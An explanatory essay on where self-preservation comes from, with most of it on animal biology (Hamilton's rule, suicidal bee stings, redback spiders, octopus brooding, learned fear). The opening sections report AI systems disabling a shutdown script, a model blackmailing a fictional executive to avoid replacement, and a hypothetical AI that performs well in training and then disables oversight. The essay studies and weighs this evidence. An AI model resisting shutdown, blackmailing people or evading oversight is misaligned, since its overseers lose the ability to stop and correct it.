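# Where self-preservation comes from: natural selection, learning and the training of AI systems

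## What is a self-preservation drive, and why does its source matter?

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a living thing alive or a machine running. In animals, biologists trace it to natural selection and to learning. Since 2024 researchers have also reported AI systems that work around attempts to switch them off, and they disagree about why. The cause matters in practice because it affects what a system will do in other situations.

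A gazelle runs from a lion. A child who once burned a hand on a stove keeps away from it. A software agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps) is working through a list of maths problems when a notice warns that requesting the next problem will shut it down. The agent disables the shutdown script and continues. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, built a test of this kind. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some models kept answering questions after the script should have stopped them.

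All three are cases of self-preservation behaviour, which is any action that keeps a system alive, unhurt or running, whatever causes it. Shutdown resistance is the AI version, and includes anything an AI system does to prevent, delay or argue against being stopped or replaced. The term self-preservation drive is narrower, and means a standing disposition to keep oneself alive or running that does not depend on any particular task. The gazelle plainly has one, because it runs from lions whether it is grazing, resting or courting. The child's avoidance is a habit about one object, though it rests on a sensitivity to pain that covers far more than stoves. It is unclear whether the agent has a drive, because disabling the script fits a drive to stay running and an attempt to finish the maths equally well.

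Philosophers and AI researchers describe this difference by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve something else. If the agent wants to keep running only so that it can solve the remaining problems, its self-preservation is instrumental and should end when the last problem is done. But an agent whose task never ends, such as keeping a power grid in balance, would always have an instrumental reason to stay on, and an observer would find that hard to tell from a drive. An agent can also have a drive without understanding what it is for. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, points out that evolution equips animals with more immediate aims, such as food and safety, which tended to lead to offspring in the environments where those animals evolved. A gazelle doesn't have to want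 descendants, or have any idea of death, for these aims to help it reproduce.

### Selection and learning

Natural selection is change in a population when inherited variants differ in how many descendants they leave. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

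1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Some gazelles bolt sooner than others.
2. Differential fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Gazelles that bolt sooner leave more young.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect. The young of quick bolters tend to leave more young themselves.

Fitness here means how strongly a variant is represented in later generations. The population changes as long as the three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how general these conditions are. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through genes or culture, and no particular reason why one variant does better. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

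He also described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, and one mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. RNA has no nervous system and no aims, yet a tube containing the chemical would fill with molecules that resist it. Selection can therefore produce a population of good survivors that have no drive to survive. Animals have such drives because they move about and meet predators, and readiness to flee is one of the heritable traits that can vary among them.

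Unlike natural selection, within-lifetime learning changes one individual's behaviour, through connections in its nervous system, and the population need not change at all. The individual learns from what happens to it. For example, a child learns to avoid a hot stove by being burned, or by hearing a parent shout before its hand gets there. The pain of a burn is an innate reward signal, an inherited internal signal that determines which behaviours an individual learns to repeat or avoid. The child was not born avoiding stoves, and its own children will have to learn about them again, but it was born with a capacity for pain that natural selection produced.

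### How developers make a language model

A language model also acquires its behaviour from several processes that change it according to some signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the usual order of development. Few companies publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of developing a family of models, so it is a convenient example.

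In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and very large for a confident wrong one. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion more from long documents. The result is a base model, which may well respond to a question with five more questions because, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, it treats an instruction as text to complete.

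Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to respond to prompts. The model is still scored on how accurately it predicts text, but the text now consists of example prompts with good responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team used about 2.3 million examples, and other AI models had written most of the worked answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes behaviour more likely when a higher score, or reward, follows it. Each scored attempt is an episode. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and uses those predictions to score the model's answers. A related method that needs less computation, direct preference optimisation, skips the second network and adjusts the model directly from the comparisons; the Olmo team used it before RL, on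 200,000 prompts. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Training raises the expected reward E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the model's attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL, notes that it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The Olmo team also discarded groups of attempts that had all earned the same reward, because without a difference in score they gave training no basis for adjusting the weights.

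Training produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments, and people then choose among them. After fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues compared checkpoints on a suite of benchmarks, asked the best candidates a set of informal "vibe-test" questions, and merged two checkpoints into one. This is the beginning of model selection, in which developers and users choose which checkpoints, models and model families to keep, release, copy or retire. Selection does not change the weights of each candidate.

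The developer releases a model by putting it into a product or publishing its weights for others to run. User feedback and performance figures then serve as a looser kind of score and guide later updates. Most models are eventually retired. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as the reason. The company retired that model on January 5, 2026, but has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so their retirement is less final than death. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement in a trial interview beforehand. This is weak evidence about a drive, because training also shapes what a model says about itself.

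None of the scores in this sequence measures how long a model stays in operation, so if training produces a self-preservation drive, it must do so indirectly. A model could pick up the habits of the people who wrote its training text, most of whom wanted to stay alive. A shutdown in the middle of an episode could reduce its reward. Developers could also happen to keep the models that behave as if they wanted to be kept. For an AI system, fitness means how strongly training and development retain a behaviour or a model. Whether self-preservation raises fitness is an empirical question at each stage.

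### The argument that machines never evolved

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with drive. On their account, intelligence is a means to a goal and does not determine what the goal is. Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and those aims are deeply rooted in even the simplest nervous systems. They argue that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that even in nature, intelligent animals do not always seek to dominate, citing female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live largely alone.

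The animal examples show that intelligence can exist without much interest in rank, but an orangutan with no interest in rank still tries to stay alive. If AI systems never underwent natural selection, they lack one known cause of a survival instinct. That is a good reason not to attribute animal motives to a machine merely because it is intelligent. But a survival instinct could have other causes, so the absence of natural selection doesn't show that AI systems lack the instinct.

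In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich divide the replies into two kinds. One, associated with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to survive, whether or not it evolved. The other, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023, is that AI systems are also under selection because they meet Lewontin's conditions.

Soon after the article appeared, LeCun answered the reply about goals in an online exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses its instinct for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of its objective. He added that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. He thereby concedes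 that self-preservation behaviour can arise in a machine that never evolved, and the dispute becomes how long the behaviour lasts and how easily people can override it. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complained that nobody in the exchange had located the real disagreement. He thought they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is a system's best course, or that training will teach it to seek power.

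The two sides have moved little in seven years. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton maintains that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that people do not work like this, since someone who agrees to fetch a coffee does not start by amassing resources and guarding against interruption. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that a system cares about its survival only if it has to maintain itself, as a cell does, so that a wrong action damages the system that took it. Nothing a chatbot writes damages its weights. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but his criterion does not rule out self-preserving behaviour, since an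 agent that disables a shutdown script keeps running whether or not anything matters to it.

A self-preservation drive can also come from sources other than evolution or reasoning about goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, treats the instrumental route as the main worry but adds that someone could give an AI system a self-preservation goal on purpose, or that well-meaning people could supply one because they wanted a more human-like companion.

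### Why the source matters for prediction

If the agent resisted shutdown because its list of maths problems was unfinished, it should stop resisting once the list is done, or once it is clearly told that the shutdown comes first. A standing drive would give it a reason to resist even when it had no task. Boudry suggests a third explanation for a well-known test in which a model blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He argues that the model was continuing a story of office intrigue in the way such stories go. On that account, how the scenario is presented matters most, and the model should resist little if it receives a dull administrative notice, even when the stakes are the same.

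In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a direct test of the unfinished-task explanation. The research team rebuilt the Palisade test so that the shutdown request came after the model had handed in its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in all 500 runs each. This is good evidence that the unfinished task caused most of the resistance to shutdown in this setting. The team acknowledges that the result does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. In the original test, Gemini also often wrote in its reasoning that the setup might be a trick, so its compliance may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a shutdown it believed was real.

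AI systems with different motives can leave the same training record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motives, compares systems that would all show the behaviour that training favours most. One pursues reward, or its own retention, as a final goal. Another wants power for some distant purpose and performs well in training so that it will be deployed. A third has only a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. After deployment, the power-seeker has reason to disable oversight when an opportunity arises, while the system with the patchwork of habits is unlikely to pursue any new strategy competently.

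Published experiments have not yet shown whether AI systems have a standing drive to preserve themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two prominent studies of self-preservation and found weak positive evidence in both. Each study relied on a conspicuous, artificial crisis. In one, the harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so a model merely solving the immediate problem would have acted the same way as one protecting itself. Neither study looked for less obvious behavior, such as hiding a capability or gathering resources well before any threat appeared, where a standing drive would differ most from a reaction to an emergency.

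## How does natural selection produce self-preservation, and when does it favour death?

Natural selection gave gazelles a drive to stay alive only because that drive helped to get genes into later generations. A gene variant becomes more common if its carriers leave more copies of it than other animals leave of the alternatives. Staying alive usually helps, since a dead gazelle has no more young. But if an animal can leave more copies by dying, selection favours dying. If survival doesn't affect the number of copies, selection doesn't promote it.

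### Hamilton's rule and the worker bee

Self-sacrifice looks as if it could never evolve. An animal that gives up its life gives up all its later offspring, so a variant that made animals do this ought to disappear. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed what this argument leaves out, which is that an animal's relatives carry copies of its genes too. According to Hamilton's rule, a variant that makes an animal help a relative at its own expense will spread if

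*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a given gene from a shared ancestor. Human full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. Giving up one child therefore pays, in copies, if a brother gains more than two children or a cousin more than eight.

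A honeybee worker that stings a mammal dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of its body. Workers rarely have offspring of their own. They are daughters of the queen, and the relatives who will carry their genes onward include the young queens that the colony rears, which are their sisters. Each bee gets half its genes from its mother, and two sisters share half of those on average, which contributes 1/4 to *r*. Male bees have only one set of chromosomes, so sisters with the same father share everything they got from him, which would add 1/2. But a queen mates with many males. If *k* males father equal numbers of her daughters, two sisters have the same father with probability 1/*k*, and so

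*r* = 1/4 + 1/(2*k*)

This gives 0.75 for one father and 0.30 for ten.

The rule can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a bear attacks, and if the colony survives, its young queens will have ten offspring between them. One worker's fatal sting raises the colony's chance of survival by 1 percentage point. The dead worker can no longer forage or stand guard, which lowers the chance by 0.4 points, so the net gain is 0.6 points and *b* is 0.006 × 10 = 0.06 offspring. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but few do. If one worker in 200 would have raised a son, *c* is 0.005. With ten fathers, *r* is 0.30, so *rb* is 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018. This is more than three times *c*, so a readiness to sting spreads. The old queen would lose all her future offspring by making the same attack. *Queens stay, workers leave* notes that honeybee queens have a smoother sting, which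 they can in principle use repeatedly.

For selection to favour suicidal defence, the defence must also raise inclusive fitness (the copies of its genes an animal leaves through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives) more than a safer defence would. *Appetite for self-destruction* gives this condition in its discussion of stingless bees that bite intruders to the death. In honeybees, a sting that tears loose delivers more venom, keeps pulsating long after the attack and releases a scent that alarms other workers. Bees that have lost their stings also continue to harass the intruder, according to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*.

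### Why animals inherit responses to particular dangers

A bee can do this just by responding to certain cues, without caring about its colony or knowing that it will die. Honeybees respond differently to different enemies. They engulf a hornet in a ball of hot bees, blow ants away by fanning their wings, and sting mammals.

Natural selection keeps responses that helped in the situations ancestors faced. One of the simplest is pulling away from pain. When a hand touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin signal the spinal cord, which signals the arm muscles, and the hand starts to move before the person feels the burn.

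Many animals also flee from anything that looms. An object on a collision course takes up more and more of the visual field. If it approaches at a steady speed, the time left before it hits is roughly its apparent size divided by the rate at which that size is growing. A shape that covers 2 degrees and is growing by 4 degrees a second will arrive in about half a second. A circuit can trigger escape when this ratio falls below some threshold, without any information about what the object is. It will respond to a hawk or a falling branch, but not to deadly things that don't loom, such as a slow poison.

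A general aim of staying alive would be much harder to evolve. The animal would need some idea of its own death and the ability to work out what might cause it, and a gazelle under attack wouldn't have time to work this out. It couldn't learn the aim by trial and error either, because an animal can learn from pain and narrow escapes but not from its own death. An animal that cared only about survival might also leave few descendants, since most small animals are safest in a burrow, where they won't feed or mate.

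Fleeing has drawbacks too, since it uses energy and takes away chances to eat or court, so biologists expect animals to flee when the risk of staying outweighs what they lose by leaving. Lizards behave roughly this way. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compared 66 species in *Island tameness* and found that lizards fled sooner from a person who approached faster, and that larger species, which are probably easier for a predator to spot, fled sooner than small ones. A few inherited sensitivities, to speed for example, would be enough to produce this behaviour without the lizard calculating anything.

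The gazelle's drive to stay alive is best understood as a large collection of such responses, together with states like pain, hunger and fear that each apply in many situations. Selection can weaken or turn off one of these parts without changing the others.

### Lizards that let people come close

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often showed no fear of people. He thought that escape behaviour had dwindled there because predators were rare or absent, which made fleeing wasted effort. Cooper and colleagues tested whether this island tameness was real or only anecdotal, using published measurements of flight initiation distance in lizards, which is how close a predator gets before the animal runs. A researcher played the predator in every case, walking steadily towards the lizard at between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second. The team excluded populations that were used to people and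 controlled statistically for body size and walking speed.

Island lizards let the researcher come closer than mainland lizards did (*p* = 0.00034), and the further an island was from the mainland, the closer the researcher got (*p* = 0.000085). Among the 25 island species and subspecies, distance from the mainland, body size and walking speed together accounted for about 65% of the variation in how close the researcher got. Family relationships explained little, which is evidence against the possibility that tame species inherited their tameness from a shared ancestor that happened to be good at reaching islands.

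Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that a lack of predators was the cause. Some evidence comes from a smaller study, Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2012), which compared populations of two closely related lizards across the Balearic Islands and found that flight distance increased with predation pressure. It is harder to show that the difference is inherited, since a lizard that has never met a predator may not have learned to be afraid. *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* notes that few studies have found an inherited component in island behaviour. The mice of Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, are one documented case.

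Some island animals are unusually wary, and these exceptions suggest that wariness depends more on danger than on living on an island. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58.2% of 146 lizards escaped when researchers chased them on seven islands, compared with 14.4% of 160 on a nearby peninsula. The paper raises the possibility that people had been collecting too many specimens, which would make humans the predator.

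Selection cannot prepare a population for a danger that hasn't arrived. When people bring cats or guns to an island, tame animals are easy prey. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* reports that an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, and attributes this largely to island animals' vulnerability to hunters and introduced predators.

### Male spiders that help females eat them

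Running away stops being useful on an island without predators, but for a male Australian redback spider, staying alive can actually reduce reproductive success. Male spiders transfer sperm with two organs near the head, called palps. According to Maydianne Andrade's laboratory at the University of Toronto Scarborough, a few seconds after a male redback inserts the first palp, he tips into a headstand, then flips through 180 degrees and lands with his back against the female's fangs. She usually begins to digest him while he is still transferring sperm.

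Andrade (1996), in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, tested whether males gain anything from being eaten by their mates. In a textbook passage reposted as *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*, the biologist Douglas Futuyma describes how Andrade gave each female two males in succession, timed the copulations and worked out which male had fathered the young. Males that the female ate had copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the second.

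Later work supports part of this. Snow and Andrade (2004), in *Pattern of sperm transfer in redback spiders*, report that copulation lasts about 25 minutes if the female eats the male and 11 if she doesn't, though they question whether the extra time helps the male by letting him transfer more sperm. Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016), in *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance in redback spiders*, found no sign that eating a mate made females less receptive to another male, which puts that effect in doubt. But they also found that the young of females that ate their mates during copulation survived better and grew faster, which may be a benefit that Andrade didn't measure.

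Andrade's laboratory estimates that a male redback that is eaten gains about twice the paternity overall of one that survives. A survivor can look for another female, but about 80% of male redbacks die before finding a mate, according to *Coy Males and Seductive Females in the Sexually Cannibalistic Colonial Spider, Cyrtophora*. If a survivor's paternity from one mating counts as 1, and he has a 20% chance of one more equally good mating, he can expect 1.2 in total, compared with 2 for the male that is eaten. Survival would do as well as death only if one further mating were certain. The danger of the search therefore increases the advantage of self-sacrifice, but it may not be essential for self-sacrifice to evolve. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, reach a similar view, citing a model in which male spiders evolve self-sacrifice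 without any such danger.

Sentenská, Poy and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*, tested whether the flip helps for some other reason, with getting eaten only a side effect. They studied the brown widow, the only other widow spider whose males somersault. They froze 28 mating pairs with liquid nitrogen, some before the flip and some after it, and X-rayed the pairs in which the male had fully inserted his palp. The flip did not push the palp any deeper. They conclude that the flip evolved because of the advantages of getting eaten.

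A redback male benefits from surviving his first copulation. The female has two sperm stores, and he needs two copulations to fill both. If he dies after the first, he may lose half the paternity to a rival. During courtship his abdomen develops a constriction that helps him survive her early bites. Selection has therefore favoured both a trait that helps him live to the second copulation and a behaviour that gets him killed.

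The behaviour also depends on particular cues, and males don't seem to judge when death will help them reproduce. In trials described in *Neutral fitness outcomes contradict inferences of sexual 'coercion' derived from male's damaging mating tactic*, 94% of males somersaulted with adult females but only 12% with immature ones, which never killed them. Yet redback males also somersault for females of a sister species in New Zealand, the katipo, although nobody has seen a katipo eat a somersaulting male.

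Katipo males don't somersault, although the two species separated only about 100,000 years ago. In *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) crossed the species and then mated the hybrid females with males of one species or the other. Of the 104 grandsons they tested, 49 somersaulted, close to the half they expected if a single location on an X chromosome controls the behaviour. A change in one small stretch of DNA can apparently add or remove a fatal sequence of movements.

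### Why selection weakens with age

Survival pays in descendants only if the animal still has something to contribute, so its value changes over a lifetime. In 1966 Hamilton worked out how strongly selection acts on a variant that changes the risk of death at one particular age. As *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* explains, he measured fitness as the rate *g* at which a population of carriers would grow, which is the solution of the Euler–Lotka equation:

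1 = Σ e^(−*gx*) *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

Here *l*(*x*) is the chance of surviving to age *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the average number of offspring at that age. The factor e^(−*gx*) gives less weight to later births in a growing population, because offspring born earlier start breeding earlier. The terms add up to 1, so each is the share of lifetime reproduction that happens at one age. A death at age three does not affect births at ages one and two, so the strength of selection on survival at any age is proportional to the sum of the terms for later ages.

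In general, selection on survival never gets stronger with age, and it weakens steadily once reproduction has begun. For example, if an animal does 40% of its reproduction at age one, 30% at two, 20% at three and 10% at four, a variant that prevents deaths before age one protects all of that reproduction. A variant that prevents deaths between ages one and two protects 60% of it, one that acts between two and three protects 30%, one that acts between three and four protects 10%, and one that acts only after the last birth protects none.

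*The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* shows that selection would weaken with age even if nothing ever died. The common explanation, that selection weakens because few wild animals live to be old, is therefore mistaken.

Selection can even favour harm in old age if it comes with a small benefit in youth. In the example, suppose a variant raises survival before age one by 2% and cuts survival between ages three and four by 15%. The early benefit adds 2% to expected lifetime reproduction, while the later harm removes 15% of the last tenth, or 1.5% of the total, so the variant spreads.

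Animals generally keep trying to survive after their last birth. An old gazelle still runs from lions because it still has the nerves and muscles that saved it when it was young, and selection wouldn't favour a genetic variant that disabled them only in old age. Parents that are still feeding or guarding their young also have a reason to survive in Hamilton's sense, since their young carry their genes. Weak selection lets bodies deteriorate, but animals usually evolve to stop keeping themselves alive at a set stage of life only if doing so helps pass on their genes.

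### Animals that breed once and die

Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez estimate that about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5%, breed once and then die. A simple model by Eric Charnov and William Schaffer shows when this pays. Let *C* be the chance that an offspring survives to breed a year later, and *P* the chance that a parent survives to breed again. Animals that have *B*₁ offspring and die multiply by *CB*₁ each year. Animals that have *B*₂ offspring and may survive multiply by *CB*₂ + *P*. Breeding once is better if

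*B*₁ − *B*₂ > *P*/*C*

Suppose one egg in a thousand produces a breeding adult. A parent with a 5% chance of breeding again then needs only 50 extra eggs to make up for dying, while a parent with a 60% chance needs 600.

Pacific salmon that swim from the ocean to the headwaters of rivers are unlikely to survive a second journey. Species that breed once spend more than 70% of their energy reserves on reproduction, while salmon and trout that breed repeatedly spend less than 60%. Populations that live in fresh water and travel short distances tend to breed repeatedly.

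The males of antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, also die after one breeding season, but for a different reason. They mate for up to 14 hours at a time, and all die within a few weeks, however often they mated. Stress hormones destroy their immune systems and tissues. Castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests but can live to breed a second year, so the surroundings don't explain the deaths. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute them to competition between males to fertilise the same females, which favours males that put all their energy into mating.

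A female octopus guards her eggs, stops eating and dies by the time they hatch. Jerome Wodinsky called the optic glands, two small organs between the eyes and the brain, a self-destruct system. In 1977 he removed them from female Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had already stopped feeding. The females abandoned their eggs, started eating again and gained weight, and some mated again. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that kept their glands.

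In *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated in octopus maternal behaviors and death*, Wang and Ragsdale (2018) followed the process in 16 brooding females of a Californian species. Each female had live crabs within reach every day. On average, the females ate for 8 days and then fasted for 11 before declining rapidly. Some slammed into the corners of the tank, and a few ate the tips of their own arms. Hunger alone does not explain this, because females of another species have survived more than 38 days without food and stayed alert. Gene activity in the optic glands pointed to several hormone systems rather than a single self-destruct hormone.

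The operation shows that a brooding octopus could still feed herself and live for months if signals from the glands didn't prevent it. But the operation also made her stop caring for her eggs. An octopus with a mutation that had the same effect would lose the whole clutch, so the mutation would spread only if later clutches more than made up for that loss. It is less clear why the ancestors of octopuses came to breed only once. One proposal is that losing their shells made them easy prey, so few would have lived to breed again anyway, but nobody has tested this across the whole group.

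### What keeps a self-preservation drive in place

Natural selection produces a self-preservation drive when inherited differences affect which animals survive, and the survivors leave more copies of their genes as a result. Frequent death alone is not enough, because if lava kills every lizard on a hillside, quick or slow, the survivors elsewhere are no better at escaping lava. The same conditions must continue for the drive to last. If the danger disappears, animals that waste less effort on fleeing do better, and mutations that damage the response no longer harm their carriers. If surviving no longer helps an animal pass on its genes, as with a male redback spider during mating, selection can reverse the response.

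Unused responses decay at very different rates. Cooper and colleagues mention a lizard population that became tamer within 30 years of its introduction to an island with fewer predators. Tammar wallabies in New Zealand, cut off from all predators, have lost all their antipredator behaviour. But deer may still respond to a kind of big cat that has been absent for thousands of years. One explanation is that a single remaining predator is enough to maintain defences against several, because the same alertness and speed work against all of them. An animal can therefore respond strongly to a danger that neither it nor any recent ancestor has met.

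## What do animals learn about staying alive, and what must be inherited first?

Many dangers are too local or too recent for natural selection to have produced a response. A gazelle can't inherit knowledge of which waterhole the lions are using this month, for example. Animals have to learn about such dangers, and this learning depends on innate reward signals such as pain, which a few people are born without.

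### People who have never felt pain

A boy in northern Pakistan put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances, and felt no pain. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off the roof of a house. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes him and six other children, from three families in one clan, who had never felt pain in any part of their bodies.

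The six children were of normal intelligence and could feel touch, warmth, pressure and tickling. When a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendons hard, they noticed the squeeze but did not find it unpleasant. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting themselves before about age four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Two had scalded themselves without feeling pain. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb.

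The cause was a fault in a single gene, SCN9A, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets sodium into pain-sensing nerve cells and helps them fire. Cox and colleagues put normal and faulty versions of the gene into cells in a dish. The normal version produced an electrical current more than a hundred times the background level, while the faulty versions produced results indistinguishable from background. Geneticists have since linked over 30 variants of the gene to the condition, according to *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes the condition in two littermates that did not react to painful stimuli and had fractures and burns.

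Pain protects people by making them stop what they are doing and rest an injured limb, and by teaching them what to avoid next time. Cox and colleagues think that people who feel no pain lack both protections, and they cite the boy on the roof as someone who never learned to avoid severe risks. We can't tell from case histories how much of the damage comes from lacking each one. But a child who bites its tongue badly enough to lose part of it has probably bitten it many times, which suggests a failure to learn.

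Knowing about pain is only a partial substitute for feeling it. The older children knew which events ought to hurt, which they must have learned from other people, and they pretended to be in pain after football tackles. Some people who don't feel pain when injured do reach adulthood in good health. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman who had burns, minor fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, but no other notable medical history apart from nerve pain that began after she gave birth. Parents' warnings and the sight of blood may provide some of the protection that pain normally does, but apparently later and less effectively.

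### Monkeys that learn fear from other monkeys

Monkeys can learn about snakes more safely by watching each other than by being bitten, since the first bite may be fatal. An experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price, summarised in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, compared 10 wild-reared rhesus monkeys with 10 laboratory-reared ones. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were very afraid of real and toy snakes and unwilling to approach food on the far side of one. Most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

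In later experiments, laboratory-reared monkeys watched a wild-reared monkey panic near a snake. Most of them quickly became intensely afraid of snakes, and they were still afraid three months later. Mineka and Cook found that a single session was enough to produce the fear.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to snakes, then edited the tapes so that the monkeys seemed to react the same way to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers each watched one version over 12 sessions.

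To test for fear, the researchers placed a toy snake or some flowers in an open box and put a treat on a ledge behind the box, so the monkey had to reach over the object to get it. Before seeing the tapes, all the monkeys reached quickly. Afterwards, those that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Those that had seen the flower version still reached over the flowers without hesitation. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same pattern for a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit.

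The monkeys noticed flowers and had no trouble telling them apart from other things. In a separate experiment, flowers on a screen signalled a food reward, and monkeys learned this about as fast as when the signal was a toy snake. The difference appeared only when the monkeys had to connect an object with fear. Because the monkeys had never seen any of these objects before, Cook and Mineka conclude that the bias is probably inherited.

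Rhesus monkeys don't seem to inherit a strong fear of snakes, but they do seem to inherit a readiness to acquire one. They may also inherit distress at the sight of another monkey's fear. Mineka and Cook found that every observer was upset in the first session, including those that could not see the snake. Only the monkeys that could see it were still upset in later sessions. If the initial distress is inborn, another monkey's fear serves as an innate reward signal, like pain but without the injury. But the distress could also be learned, since monkeys that live near others may have learned that alarm comes before trouble.

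It is less certain that these monkeys readily learn to fear snakes and crocodiles because those animals killed their ancestors. Many venomous snakes live in India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, but Cook and Mineka had little evidence that crocodiles preyed on the monkeys. The monkeys' fear of crocodiles could be a fear of snakes that extends to similar shapes. It is also unclear from the experiments which features of a snake matter, since the toys were not slimy, fast or unpredictable. Cook and Mineka suggested testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. If their explanation is right, those primates should lack the bias. The evidence that humans have a similar bias when learning from others is mixed.

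### How infants learn to avoid a drop

When babies start to crawl, they will go straight off a bed or the top of a staircase unless someone stops them. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) cites mothers' reports that babies avoid such drops within two to four weeks of starting to crawl.

Psychologists study this change safely with a visual cliff, a large table with a clear plastic top. Tiles lie directly under the plastic on the shallow side and four feet below it on the deep side, so the deep side looks like a drop. The baby's mother stands across the deep side and calls. Babies who have just begun to crawl tend to go straight to her, while those with more crawling experience tend to refuse to cross.

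Older babies have usually crawled for longer, so the change could be due to age. To separate age from experience, researchers randomly assigned some infants who could not yet crawl to practise driving a small motorised cart with a joystick. They lowered each infant towards both sides of the cliff and measured heart rate. Heart rate differed more between the deep and shallow sides in the infants who had driven the cart. Moving around under their own control had apparently made them warier of the drop.

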